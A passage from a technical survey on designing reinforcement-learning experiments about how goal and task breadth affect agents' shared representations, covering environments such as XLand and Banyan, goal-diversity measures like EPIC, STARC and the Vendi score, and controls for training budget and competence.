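Most of this variety doesn't add depth as Richens and colleagues define it. The predicates in an option must be true at the same moment, and the agent needs to satisfy only one option. A goal with nine predicates therefore has a depth of 1, even if the agent must do many things to achieve it.

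Stooke and colleagues tested their final agent on 11,746 tasks it hadn't trained on. It earned at least some reward on every task a human could solve. Its median score was 112% of a reference score calculated from the best mixture of earlier agents. The agent could also play hand-designed games, such as hide and seek and capture the flag, that it had never seen in training.

This generalisation was impressive at the time, but it came from training at a single, very large breadth. Stooke and colleagues also changed the training tasks as the agent improved, choosing ones that were neither too easy nor too hard. Removing this selection from an already simplified version of their method lowered the agent's score on the harder part of the test set by about 65%.

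Selecting tasks in this way complicates a breadth sweep. Two agents might each have access to a million tasks, but one might spend most of its training on a few thousand of them. Because the selection depends on what the agent can already do, its effective breadth is determined partly by training and not only by the researcher. Matthews and colleagues used a similar method in Kinetix, favouring levels that the agent solved some of the time. A researcher could handle this problem by recording which tasks each agent trained on, or by giving every agent a selection fixed in advance.

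The design of the XLand agent also makes it poor evidence that breadth leads to shared variables. Its main memory receives images and some information about what the agent is holding, but the goal comes in only at a later stage. For a given history of observations, the memory therefore has the same contents under every goal, so the architecture builds in some of the sharing that a sweep is supposed to test for.

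Stooke and colleagues also trained the network to report whether each predicate in the current goal was true. If a probe found that the memory encoded the distance between two spheres, this extra training could explain the result even if task breadth had no effect. A cleaner experiment would train only on reward and give the whole network access to the goal.

### Changing what happens when objects meet

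XLand's physics stayed the same from task to task. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) introduced XLand 2.0, which adds production rules that change how the environment behaves. Each rule has a condition and a list of objects that appear when the condition is met. For example, when a yellow sphere and a black cube come near each other, both might disappear and a purple cube might take their place. XLand 2.0 can hide some or all of a task's rules, so the agent must discover them by experiment.

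The team trained an agent, called the Adaptive Agent, to adapt to a new task over several attempts without changing its weights. It improved with further attempts on more than 80% of the test tasks. On 30 hand-designed tasks, it improved about as quickly as human players.

The team also compared two pools of training tasks. Each task combined a world, which is a physical layout, with a game, which consists of a goal and its production rules. The small pool had 4,000 worlds and 50,000 games, giving 200 million combinations, while the large one had 50,000 worlds and 500,000 games, giving 25 billion. Agents trained on the large pool scored higher on new tasks, especially those where scores were lowest, and larger networks benefited more from it.

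The comparison doesn't show which kind of variety helped, because worlds increased by a factor of 12.5 and games by a factor of ten, and each game can bring new goals and new rules. There were only two pools, so we don't know how performance changes between those two sizes. The team also used a single seed for each setting because it had seen performance vary little between seeds, but internal representations could vary more, as they did in Park's city models.

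Larger networks benefited from more tasks, which is relevant to the dispute about spare capacity. The team suggests that large networks are especially prone to overfitting a small pool of tasks. This fits the idea that spare capacity lets a network form separate routines, but the team inferred the overfitting from test scores and didn't look for such routines inside the network.

A huge number of tasks can also leave gaps. The Adaptive Agent couldn't solve one hand-designed task that humans could, which required using one object as a tool to move another. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand, so more tasks from the same generator would probably include few examples. If a generator never produces tasks that require the agent to track some variable, drawing more samples from it won't add that requirement.

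XLand is hard to use for a sweep because, according to Nikulin and colleagues, one training run of the Adaptive Agent takes five weeks and the environment isn't publicly available.

### A public gridworld with rules and goals

Nikulin and colleagues built XLand-MiniGrid partly to get around these obstacles. It uses production rules like those of XLand 2.0, but in a two-dimensional grid. In one task, the agent has to put a blue pyramid next to a purple square, which replaces both with a red circle, and then put the red circle next to a green one. If it puts the purple square next to a yellow circle instead, the task becomes impossible.

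The program generates a task backwards by picking a goal, then a rule that creates an object needed for that goal, then rules that create the objects needed for that rule, and so on. At first, the grid contains only the objects that these rules need but don't create, in new random positions each time. The program also adds distractor rules, which use up needed objects without making anything useful.

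These dead ends, like a door that stays unlocked, break a condition of the theorem about many goals. To apply the theorem to XLand-MiniGrid, a researcher would have to remove the irreversible rules or add rules that restore the lost objects. The rules are also deterministic, so she would have to add randomness, such as a pair of objects that combine only 70% of the time.

The library comes with four ready-made collections of tasks, called trivial, small, medium and high. Each has a million tasks, and medium and high also have versions with three million. Each later collection is more varied and includes the kinds of tasks in the earlier ones.

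As these collections get broader, their tasks also get deeper. Tasks in the trivial collection need no production rules, while those in the larger collections can have up to 18. If agents trained on the high collection represented more variables than agents trained on the trivial one, the researcher couldn't tell whether variety or longer chains of steps caused the difference.

Taking samples of different sizes from one collection would be better. For instance, one agent could train on 100 tasks from medium, another on 10,000 and another on 500,000, with separate tasks for testing. The average depth would then be about the same for every agent, especially if the researcher balanced the smallest sample. *ARM-FM* used the first 1,000 tasks in medium, so such samples are easy to create.

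Taking more tasks from a collection increases the variety of both goals and rules, because each goal comes with the rules for making its objects. To vary goals alone, a researcher could write one set of rules and use it in every task. For example, a pyramid and a square would always make a red circle, but the agent might have to put the circle next to a green ball in one task and a yellow key in another. The library allows custom collections like this. It also stores the grid, the agent's position, the rules and the goal in one data structure, which makes labels for probes easy to extract.

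Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2024) showed in *XLand-100B* that training on many of these tasks is practical. They trained one agent on 65,000 medium tasks for 25 billion steps, and let it see the goal and the rules. The agent generalised quite well to new tasks without further training, though they didn't try to maximise this. Their program ran at about a million steps per second on one GPU. At that rate, 25 billion steps would take around seven hours.

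This general training was necessary because agents that started from scratch on the hardest tasks sometimes never earned any reward. A narrow agent in XLand-MiniGrid could therefore fail for the same reason as Procgen agents on a single hard level. A comparison of what narrow and broad agents encode should use goals that the narrow agents can also learn.

### Widening one axis at a time

Seth and colleagues designed their gridworld, Banyan, so that a researcher can widen its axes separately. The agent makes a goal object by combining or transforming other objects, and it sees the whole grid and the goal but not the recipe. A task has three parts:

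- The layout, which consists of the walls and the starting positions of the objects.
- The recipe's structure, which specifies how many steps there are and how they depend on one another.
- The object assignment, which specifies the actual objects in the recipe.

In Banyan, the table of which objects combine and what they produce is the same across tasks. This makes it close to the condition with many goals and fixed rules, although the combinations that end an episode with a penalty depend on the task.

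Banyan also controls for depth by making each episode equally likely to have a task of any depth from one to six, however many tasks are in the training set. With 40 starting objects, there are at most 780 tasks that need a single combination, about 270,000 with two layers of combinations, and about 24 billion with three, counting only recipes with a balanced structure. Sampling evenly from all of these would almost never produce an easy task.

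In their single-axis experiments, Seth and colleagues trained agents on one set of tasks, then switched to new ones and measured how far success fell at the switch. Adding layouts, object assignments or recipe structures to the first set made the drop smaller. The result held for two training algorithms, one run with ten seeds and the other with three.

But only adding recipe structures seemed to help agents learn the tasks in the first place. Agents that had trained on more structures were also much better at retaining or improving their skill at the old tasks after training on the new ones, while adding layouts or objects made no visible difference to this.

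Seth and colleagues suggest that this is because an agent can reuse the same order of steps when the walls or objects change, but needs a new order when the structure changes. If so, adding a hundred layouts and adding a hundred structures can have quite different effects.

To find out why breadth helped, they also tested the hypothesis that varied training produces better representations, which in turn produce better predictions. They measured how badly agents predicted their future rewards when the agents first encountered the new tasks. Agents with more varied training made smaller errors, which fits the hypothesis but doesn't show whether the agents shared encodings across recipes.

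In a more suggestive experiment, they used the version with ten sets in sequence and gave some agents a separate output layer for each set, while sharing the rest of the network across sets. Agents with a single output layer got better at old tasks by learning new ones, but agents with separate output layers did not. This suggests that some of the benefit of breadth depends on shared parameters close to the agent's choice of action. A researcher who looked for sharing only in the earlier layers might miss it.

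Breadth also helped outside gridworlds. In a simulation where the agent moves objects by bumping into them, success fell by about 0.95 at the switch when the first set had one object assignment, and by about 0.5 when it had 1,000. The smaller drop is still large, so even 1,000 assignments left the agents far from mastering the general task.

*Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests on a smaller scale whether breadth along one axis can replace breadth along another. In its ColorGrid environment, each square carries a reward, and the agent must find the best square and stay there. The experiment combined a set of environments with a set of reward functions and varied the size of each separately. With a standard method for training agents to adapt to new tasks, adding either environments or reward functions improved generalisation, but the performance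 gap between familiar and new tasks closed only when training included a diverse mixture of both.

The result depended on the training method. The paper also reports tests of agents that learn about an environment before they receive a reward function. These agents could adapt to new rewards, but their performance collapsed as soon as training included more than one environment. A sweep that used only this kind of agent might make breadth of environments look harmful in general.

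These results are another reason to vary goals and environments separately and together. Banyan is a good starting point for varying goals and layouts, while XLand-MiniGrid also lets a researcher change the rules. Procgen and Kinetix normally have only one goal each, so they are better suited to testing whether an agent encodes the same variables across layouts.

| Environment | Goals | Layouts | Rules of change | Appearance | Where to read the true state |
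|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procgen, including CoinRun | Fixed in each game, apart from the target ships in Plunder | Vary | Mostly fixed; Bossfight is an exception | Varies with the level | Inside the game's program |
| Kinetix | Fixed | Vary, including the machine the agent controls | Fixed physics | Colours show each shape's role | In the usual observation |
| Crafter and Craftax | Fixed list, but a researcher can reward subsets | Vary | Fixed | Mostly fixed | In the simulator |
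| XLand | Vary | Vary | Fixed physics, but other players vary | Lighting varies | In the simulator, which isn't public |
| XLand 2.0 | Vary | Vary | Vary | Lighting varies | In the simulator, which isn't public |
| XLand-MiniGrid | Vary | Object positions vary; the researcher chooses the rooms | Vary | Fixed symbols | In the stored state |
| Banyan | Vary | Vary | Fixed table of combinations | Fixed symbols | In the observation |

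## Putting a number on goal diversity

Nikulin and colleagues built the four ready-made collections in XLand-MiniGrid to differ in variety, but each holds a million tasks. Plotting results against the number of tasks would therefore put all four at the same point on the horizontal axis.

The number of goals also depends on how a program writes them. Stooke and colleagues point out that, in XLand, a goal to see a purple sphere or not see one is the same as a goal to hold a yellow cube or not hold one, because both give reward at every moment. Every policy is optimal for such a goal, so the agent has nothing to learn from it. There are about 5 × 10^20 ways to write an XLand goal with nine predicates, but Stooke and colleagues could only bound the number of distinct goals, because counting them exactly is a hard combinatorial problem.

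Tasks can also contain one another. In Banyan, Seth and colleagues required every shallow task to be part of a deeper one. A set with 256 recipe structures therefore has 1,536 tasks, one for each structure at each of six depths, but they count its diversity as 256.

### Two sets of four goals

A small example makes it possible to compare the alternatives. Suppose an agent faces a panel of three switches, x1, x2 and x3, each either off (0) or on (1). At each step it flips one switch or waits, and it earns 1 if the step ends with the goal satisfied. A researcher has two sets of training goals:

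- Set A rewards x1 on, x2 on, both of these on, and exactly one of them on (x1-xor-x2).
- Set B rewards x1 on, x2 on, x3 on, and all three on.

The panel has eight states. The columns below give the settings of x1, x2 and x3 in order, and each row gives a goal's reward.

| Goal | Set | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | A, B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
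| x2 | A, B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x1-and-x2 | A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x1-xor-x2 | A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x3 | B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All three | B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Both sets have four goals, but x3 makes no difference to any reward in Set A.

### Entropy of the goal distribution

If the program draws goal g with probability p(g), the entropy of the distribution is

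$$H = -\sum_g p(g)\log_2 p(g)$$

When all four goals are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits for either set. If x1 came up in 97% of episodes and the other three in 1% each, the entropy would fall to 0.24 bits, equivalent to about 1.2 equally likely goals.

Entropy is useful for checking how evenly training is spread over the goals. It is a poor guide to encoding, sharing or convergence, because it depends only on the probabilities and would be the same if all four goals were nearly identical.

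The entropy of the goal distribution is easy to compute when the generator's probabilities are known, but estimating it from samples is unreliable in a very large goal space. If a researcher draws 10,000 goals from XLand and they all differ, her estimate will be 13.3 bits. She would get the same estimate from any other generator that produced no repeats in 10,000 draws.

### Rank and singular values

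The table of rewards is a matrix with one row per goal and one column per state. Its rank is the largest number of rows one can choose so that none is a weighted sum of the others. In Set A, the reward for x1-xor-x2 equals the reward for x1, plus the reward for x2, minus twice the reward for x1-and-x2, so the rank is 3. No such relation holds in Set B, so its rank is 4.

In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) say that goals "span" the state space when the rank equals the number of states. They use this condition when recovering an environment's dynamics. The panel would need at least eight goals to meet it.

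The singular values show how close a set is to having a lower rank, which the rank alone does not, because they measure how much the rows vary along each independent direction. They are 2.97, 1.78, 1.41 and 0 for Set A, and 2.90, 1.41, 1.41 and 0.77 for Set B. The 0.77 is small because the goal with all three switches on gives reward in only one state, where the other goals also give reward.

This measure suits claims about convergence, such as the one in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* about tasks that span the underlying variables. But spanning the variables is different from having a high rank. The goals x1, x2 and x1-and-x2 have rank 3, as do the goals x1, x2 and x3, but only the second set involves all three switches. With ten switches, the rank could reach 1,024, though ten single-switch goals would be enough to cover every variable.

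The rank also doesn't depend on how hard a variable is to observe. If x3 were in a locked room, the agent would have to go there, look, and remember what it saw, but the matrix would not change.

In a large environment, the matrix is too big to write out. Thirty switches have over a billion states, so the researcher would have to sample them and might miss goals that are rarely rewarded. A goal that requires ten particular switches to be on is rewarded in one state out of 1,024, and a random sample of 500 states has a 61% chance of containing none of the rewarded states. The goal's row would then be all zeros and add nothing to the rank.

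### Distances between goals

Stooke and colleagues define the distance between two goals as the share of states in which one gives a reward and the other doesn't. Situations in which the same predicates are true count as one state. On the panel, the goals x1 and x2 differ in four of the eight states, so their distance is 0.5.

This distance takes little compute to calculate for goals built from a short list of predicates, but it is small between any two rare goals. For example, if two goals each give reward in a different single state out of 1,024, their distance is only 0.002 because they differ in just two states, even though an agent would have to act differently to achieve them.

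Another problem is that different reward functions can have the same optimal policy. Doubling every reward does not change which policy is best, and neither does potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to s′, where Φ assigns a number to each state and γ is the discount on future rewards. For example, a program might reward the agent a little for each step towards a box and penalise it for each step away.

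EPIC, a distance introduced by Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, is unaffected by either kind of change. The calculation first puts each reward function R into a standard form that removes shaping:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') - m(s) + \gamma\, m(s') - \gamma M$$

Here m(s) is the average reward for a move out of state s, with the action and the next state drawn at random from distributions the researcher chooses, and M is the average of m(s) over states drawn in the same way. The distance is then

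$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

where ρ is the correlation between the two standardised rewards over a chosen sample of transitions. It runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones.

On the panel, the reward depends only on the state the agent arrives in, so most of the terms cancel and C(R) is the reward minus its average. If all states are equally likely, x1 and x2 have a correlation of 0 and a distance of 0.71. For x1 and x1-and-x2, the correlation is 0.58 and the distance is 0.46. For x1-and-x2 and x1-xor-x2, they are −0.58 and 0.89. The two rare goals that looked almost identical before are now 0.71 apart.

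EPIC requires no trained agent. Gleave and colleagues computed approximate EPIC distances for a set of reward functions in a simple physics task in 17 seconds. But the result depends on which transitions are sampled. To show this, they designed a reward function that gives more reward at a decoy location than at the true goal. Its distance from the true reward was 0.017 when they sampled transitions from random movement, which rarely reached the decoy, and about 0.40 when they mixed random and expert movement. In a large environment, the sample will cover only a small share of transitions. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses this problem.

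EPIC also leaves out how the environment works. If the agent could no longer wait and had to flip exactly one switch at every step, the number of switches on would alternate between odd and even whatever it did. Every policy would then be equally good at the goal "an odd number of switches on," but the EPIC distance between this goal and x1 would still be 0.71.

STARC, by Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), uses the environment's transition function to avoid this. One version standardises the reward as

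$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\left[R(s,a,S') - V(s) + \gamma V(S')\right]$$

where S′ is the state that action a actually leads to, and V is the future reward a fixed policy (such as random action) expects from a state. The calculation then divides c(R) by its size and measures how far apart the results are. For the odd-number goal, c(R) is zero everywhere, as it should be for a goal that the agent can't influence.

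Skalse and colleagues proved that a STARC distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. In tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, their version correlated with regret at 0.856, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. Its estimates are less reliable in continuous environments. In a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between two equivalent rewards was about 0.9 instead of zero, though the method still ranked the reward functions correctly.

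These distances are most useful for testing sharing and generalisation. A researcher can use them to pick pairs of goals that really differ, and to check that the test goals aren't just training goals written differently. EPIC is the natural choice if the rules vary between tasks, and STARC if they stay fixed.

The obvious single measure of diversity is the average distance over all pairs of goals. With EPIC distances, this average is 0.65 for Set A and 0.63 for Set B, so Set A scores as slightly more diverse even though none of its goals involve x3. A pairwise average can't reflect the fact that x1-xor-x2 is a combination of the other three goals, because that relationship doesn't appear in any single pair.

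### The effective number of goals

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted a measure from ecology that does account for such combinations. Ecologists describe a habitat by its effective number of species, which is lower than the actual number if a few species dominate. The Vendi score extends this count to items that are partly similar.

The researcher fills an n-by-n matrix K with the similarity between each pair of goals, where each goal has a similarity of 1 with itself. If λ1, …, λn are the eigenvalues of K/n, which sum to 1, the score is

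$$VS = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right)$$

Four identical goals give a score of 1, and four completely dissimilar goals give 4.

Using the EPIC correlations as similarities gives Set A eigenvalues of 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 0, and a score of 2.83. Set B has eigenvalues of 0.41, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.09, and a score of 3.56. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) generalises the score to a family that differs in how much weight small eigenvalues get. At one end of the family, the score is the number of nonzero eigenvalues, which is 3 for Set A and 4 for Set B. The order-2 version gives less weight to small eigenvalues and yields 2.67 for Set A and 3.29 for Set B.

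The Vendi score is probably the best single number for the horizontal axis when plotting the results of a sweep over goals, such as convergence against breadth. But it depends heavily on how similarity is measured. If similarity is correlation, "x1 on" and "x1 off" count as one goal, because their correlation of −1 makes one of the two eigenvalues zero. This is reasonable for counting the variables an agent must track, since both goals require the same one, but wrong for counting the different things it must do. Using (1 + ρ)/2 would separate the two goals, but four unrelated goals would then score only 2.93 instead of 4.

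Researchers often measure the similarity between tasks by comparing text embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing what each task description means. *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026) argues that methods based on task descriptions mostly measure surface diversity, which may not reflect the abilities a model learns. For goals on a panel of switches, similarity between rewards is a safer measure.

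Computing the score from the full matrix for n goals takes time proportional to n³, or about 10^12 operations for 10,000 goals. Friedman and Dieng show that the time is proportional to only d²n if each goal has a list of d features and the similarity of two goals is the dot product of their lists. If the features were rewards in 500 sampled states, that would be about 2.5 billion operations, though rare goals would again be easy to miss.

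### Differences in what the agent has to do

A researcher can also compare the behaviours that goals require, for example by finding the share of states in which no single action is best for both goals in a pair. On the panel, the goals x1 and x2 conflict only when both are off, since the agent can't flip both at once. The goals x1-and-x2 and x1-xor-x2 conflict in three quarters of the states.

The share, averaged over pairs, is 0.25 for Set A and 0.125 for Set B. Set B scores lower because its goals are compatible. An agent could satisfy all of them without reading the goal description by turning on all three switches and then waiting, and it would lose at most two steps' reward on the way. No such routine exists for Set A, because an agent can't have both switches on and exactly one on at the same time.

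An agent trained on Set B might use the same encoding of x3 under every goal only because it does the same thing under every goal. Adding goals that require a switch to be off would force the agent to behave differently across goals, so a finding that the encoding is shared would be more informative.

*VendiRL* (2025) applies the Vendi score to an agent's skills, which would be another way to summarise behaviour. But the simple conflict measure can't provide the similarities that the score needs, because they would be inconsistent. The goal x1-and-x2 never conflicts with x1 or x2, although x1 and x2 conflict with each other.

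The main difficulty is finding the best behaviours. In a large environment this means training agents, perhaps one for every goal, and any failures in training will distort the measure. Identical behaviour can also hide different goals. Gleave and colleagues built two reward functions for a small gridworld that had the same best route when the agent always moved as intended. When the agent could slip, the best policy for one of them took a detour to avoid a cliff. The EPIC distance between the two rewards was 0.27, but comparing behaviour without slipping would have shown no difference.

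### Goal depth

Every goal on the panel has a depth of 1, including the one with all three switches on, because each has only one condition to meet. The goal "Turn x1 on, then off, then on again" has a depth of 3, though it involves only one switch. Depth is therefore separate from variety, and researchers should record it alongside a measure such as the Vendi score.

Depth is the right measure for claims about world models, since the error bound proved by Richens and colleagues tightens as goals get deeper. The program that generates a goal can also easily record its depth. But "depth" can mean different things. In Banyan, it is the length of the longest chain of steps in a recipe. The agent's stated goal is only to make the final object, which counts as one sub-goal under Richens and colleagues' definition, even if the recipe has six layers. The researcher should record recipe depth and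 goal depth separately.

### Where the measures disagree

| Measure | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of goals | 4 | 4 |
| Entropy | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Rank | 3 | 4 |
| Average share of states with different rewards | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Average EPIC distance | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Average STARC distance | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Vendi score | 2.83 | 3.56 |
| Average share of states with conflicting actions | 0.25 | 0.125 |
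| Goal depth | 1 | 1 |
| Goals whose reward depends on x1, x2 and x3 | 3, 3 and 0 | 2, 2 and 2 |

(The STARC figures assume a discount of 0.95 and a random policy, and are scaled to run from 0 to 1.)

Set B is broader by rank and Vendi score, while Set A is broader by average distance and by behaviour. Researchers who chose their measure after seeing the results could therefore report that breadth increased or decreased. They should choose it beforehand, based on the claim they want to test.

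Only the last row shows which variables the goals involve. A reward depends on a variable if changing that variable alone changes the reward in at least one state. For goals written as formulas, a program can usually find these variables by checking which ones appear, though it should first remove any that cancel out, such as x3 in "x3 on or x3 off."

This count is most useful for claims about encoding, but it can mislead when variables are correlated. If x3 always matched x1 during training, an agent could succeed at "x3 on" by tracking x1 alone. The count also gives equal weight to strong and weak dependence. Flipping x3 always changes the reward for "x3 on," but changes the reward for "all three on" in only a quarter of states.

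### Variables that no goal rewards

Suppose a researcher trains one agent on Set A and another on Set B, and only the second encodes x3. Set B has a higher rank and Vendi score, but two of its goals also reward x3 directly. An agent whose only goal was "x3 on" would have to track x3 too, so the result isn't evidence that breadth made the agent represent more of its environment.

A better test uses a variable that matters but isn't rewarded. She could change the rules so that x3 is a power supply and switch x1 moves only while x3 is on. Set A's rewards would stay the same, but some of its goals would now require the agent to know about x3.

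| Current goal | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | Rewarded | Irrelevant | Needed but unrewarded |
| x2 | Irrelevant | Rewarded | Irrelevant |
| x1-and-x2 | Rewarded | Rewarded | Needed but unrewarded |
| x1-xor-x2 | Rewarded | Rewarded | Irrelevant |

The goal x1-xor-x2 doesn't need the power supply because the agent can always achieve it by flipping x2. Measures based only on rewards, including rank, EPIC and the Vendi score as computed here, would not change, so the researcher would have to record the new dependence separately.

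An informative test is to measure how well the agent encodes x3 when its current goal is x2. An agent with a separate routine for each goal has no use for x3 in its x2 routine, whereas an agent that keeps one record of the panel for all its goals should still include x3. The experimenter could then add more goals that don't reward x3, while keeping the share of episodes that need x3 constant. If the agent then encoded x3 better under the x2 goal, the improvement would be harder to explain by direct reward.

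Letcher and colleagues offer some evidence that agents can learn about unrewarded variables. They trained agents to move the tip of a simulated two-jointed arm to four positions, then inferred the environment model most consistent with the agents' estimates of future reward. The model was accurate for the arm's velocity, although no goal had rewarded velocity. Policies trained entirely inside this model were close to optimal at reaching a target velocity.

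In another task, an underpowered car has to build up speed to climb a hill. One agent trained on four position goals and another on four velocity goals. The models extracted from the two agents were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics.

These velocities were unrewarded but still relevant, because the next position of an arm or a car depends on its velocity. Letcher and colleagues therefore limit their tentative generalisation to variables that depend on one another. In the original version of Set A, x3 affects neither the rewards nor the other switches, so correct estimates of future reward contain no information about whether it is on or off. The agents also received velocity as an input, and the method used their reward estimates, so the result doesn't show how their activations encode velocity or whether they share an encoding across goals.

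On a small panel, a researcher can test whether a goal needs a variable by checking whether any policy that ignores the variable is optimal. In a large environment, she could hide the variable and measure how much performance falls, but this may take a new training run for each variable. XLand-MiniGrid makes this easier because it stores each task as a tree, with the goal at the root and the rules below it. A program can read from the tree which objects the agent must combine to reach the goal, most of which are not named in the goal itself. The program should also list the objects in the distractor rules, since an agent may need to know where they are to avoid using up something it needs.

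## Controls for training budget, competence, state coverage and seed variance

If agents trained on 1,000 goals share more state variables than agents trained on ten, something other than the number of goals may explain the difference. The broadly trained agents have also practised each goal less, visited more of the environment, and perhaps faced harder tasks with the same number of units. A few unusual runs could also produce the difference by chance.

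### Practice on each goal

A researcher who adds goals can hold constant either the total amount of training or the amount on each goal, but not both. In *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds*, Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on between one and 16 mathematical tasks and fixed the total at 20,000 updates of 64 examples. The networks with one task therefore saw 1.28 million examples of it, while those with 16 saw about 80,000 of each. Each task had 490,000 training examples, so the one-task networks went through the full set more than twice, and the 16-task networks never saw most of the examples for each task.

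Meng and colleagues thought unequal training totals would be the more serious problem. They checked the effect of exposure on only one transfer task, where doubling the broadest network's training improved its score, but it still scored lower than a narrower network.

A sweep can include both, for example, an arm that fixes total training at a billion steps and an arm that fixes exposure at a million steps per goal.

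| Goals | Steps per goal with a fixed total | Total steps with fixed exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 million | 10 million |
| 100 | 10 million | 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 1 billion |

Sharing might rise with breadth in the first arm because the broad agents never practise one goal enough to form a separate routine for it, and in the second because they train 100 times longer. A rise in both arms is better evidence for an effect of breadth, but the two rises could still have different causes.

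Saving copies of the ten-goal agents throughout training helps to test whether the amount of training explains the difference in sharing between breadths. Total training and practice per goal increase together within a run, so if sharing stays flat between 10 million and a billion steps, neither is likely to explain the difference. If sharing changes, as the strategies of Wurgaft and colleagues' models did late in training, the researcher can see how much of the difference training length might explain.

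The saved copies also provide the fixed-exposure arm without extra training, unless the program lowers the learning rate on a schedule tied to the planned training length. In that case, a copy saved at step 10 million would differ from an agent whose training was planned to end there.

### Agents that are equally competent

After a billion steps, the ten-goal agents might succeed 95% of the time and the 1,000-goal agents 60%. If the 1,000-goal agents encode the key's position poorly, that may be because they have not finished learning.

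Comparing agents at matched success requires goals that all of them trained on. The researcher can get these by nesting the goal sets, as Meng and colleagues did, so that the ten goals are also among the 100 and the 1,000. She then tests every checkpoint on those ten goals and compares the agents at the first checkpoint where each reaches 80% success. With 500 episodes, the standard error at that level is about 1.8 percentage points, so it would be safer to require 80% on several evaluations in a row.

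Plotting sharing against success for all the saved copies is more informative. If the curves for ten, 100 and 1,000 goals coincide, breadth seems to affect sharing only by changing competence. If the 1,000-goal curve lies above the others, agents trained on 1,000 goals show more sharing than equally successful agents trained on fewer.

Matching can also hide a real effect. If agents need a shared record of the key to reach 80%, every agent at that level will have one, including the few narrow agents that happened to develop it. The researcher should therefore report the unmatched comparison as well.

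### The states an agent visits

An agent that only fetches the green ball has little reason to enter the corner where the blue box is, while an agent with hundreds of goals goes there often. If only the second agent encodes the box's position, that may be because it has seen the box from more places.

The researcher can separate goals from experience by training narrow-goal agents on a broad agent's experience:

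1. Train a broad agent and save its transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state.
2. Calculate the reward that each transition would have earned under the narrow set of goals.
3. Train a new network on the saved transitions with only those rewards.
4. Train another new network on the same transitions with the rewards for all the goals.

The last two networks have the same experience and differ only in their goals. The fourth step is necessary because the original broad agent chose its own actions as it learned, rather than learning from a fixed record.

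The learning algorithm must be able to learn from actions that another agent chose. Kleuker, Ponse and colleagues explain in *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026) that a one-step method can use transitions from any policy, whereas summing rewards over several steps introduces a bias from the policy that earned them. Their multi-step method did well on stored data without correcting for this bias, but that data came from earlier versions of the same agent. The mismatch between the two policies would probably be larger for a narrow agent learning from a broad agent's data.

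A simpler control starts the narrow agents' episodes from states that broad agents visited. This keeps the ordinary training algorithm, and it is easy in XLand-MiniGrid, where a program can save and restore the whole state. But it only partly equalises experience, because the narrow agent still chooses its own actions after the starting state.

Researchers should record every agent's activations on the same set of states, whichever control they use. Otherwise a broad agent might score differently just because its test states were more varied.

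### Difficulty, capacity and appearance

Broader training sets can also contain harder goals, as can happen when Crafter achievements are chosen at random. Using the same mix of depths at every breadth helps, but two goals of equal depth can still differ in how far the agent must walk or how easily it can ruin the attempt. A researcher could control difficulty more strictly by training a reference agent on the whole pool, sorting the goals into easy, medium and hard by its success rate, and using the same proportions of each in every training set.

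A wider mixture of tasks can make training noisier even if the tasks are equally hard. In *Dynamic Value Estimation for Single-Task Multi-Scene Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the sample variance during the first five million steps of training rose with the number of levels and flattened out after about 1,000 levels. This noise might affect what a network learns regardless of what its goals are. One way to check is to train extra narrow agents on batches small enough that their updates are as noisy as the broad agents'.

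Capacity is harder to control. A network of fixed size has fewer units per goal as goals are added. Enlarging the network would compensate, but it could also remove the effect under study, because a shortage of units is one proposed reason why breadth would lead to sharing. Repeating the sweep at several network sizes is better. If broad agents share variables even in networks with plenty of room for separate routines, a shortage of units can't be the whole explanation.

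*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) similarly advises testing a range of sizes, and reporting them all, when comparing algorithms whose capacity is hard to equate. An experiment on the dungeon game NetHack suggests that testing a single size could be misleading. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020) compared five sizes for the network's final layer in agents trained on a limited set of generated games. Larger layers improved results when the task was to score points, but not when it was to find the staircase.

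Networks with the same number of units can differ in their ability to learn. In *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, Lyle (2022) identified "capacity loss," in which networks become less able to fit new targets during reinforcement learning. Agents trained on broad and narrow sets of tasks might lose this ability at different rates. Researchers can measure this ability by copying each trained network, training the copy to produce arbitrary outputs, and recording the error that remains after a fixed number of updates.

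Adding goals also changes what the agent sees if the new goals have new colours and shapes. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models*, isolated the effect of appearance by taking a fixed set of recorded movements and drawing each one in one of several visual styles, so the underlying states and actions were identical whether there was one style or 24. They trained models on these recordings to predict the results of actions, then planned with them. With their baseline model, success at Push-T fell from 72% with one style to 9% with 24, but success at another task, Cube, stayed at about 61%.

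Appearance alone can therefore have a large effect or almost none. The simplest control in a sweep over goals is to put the same range of objects and colours in every agent's rooms, including objects that none of that agent's goals involve.

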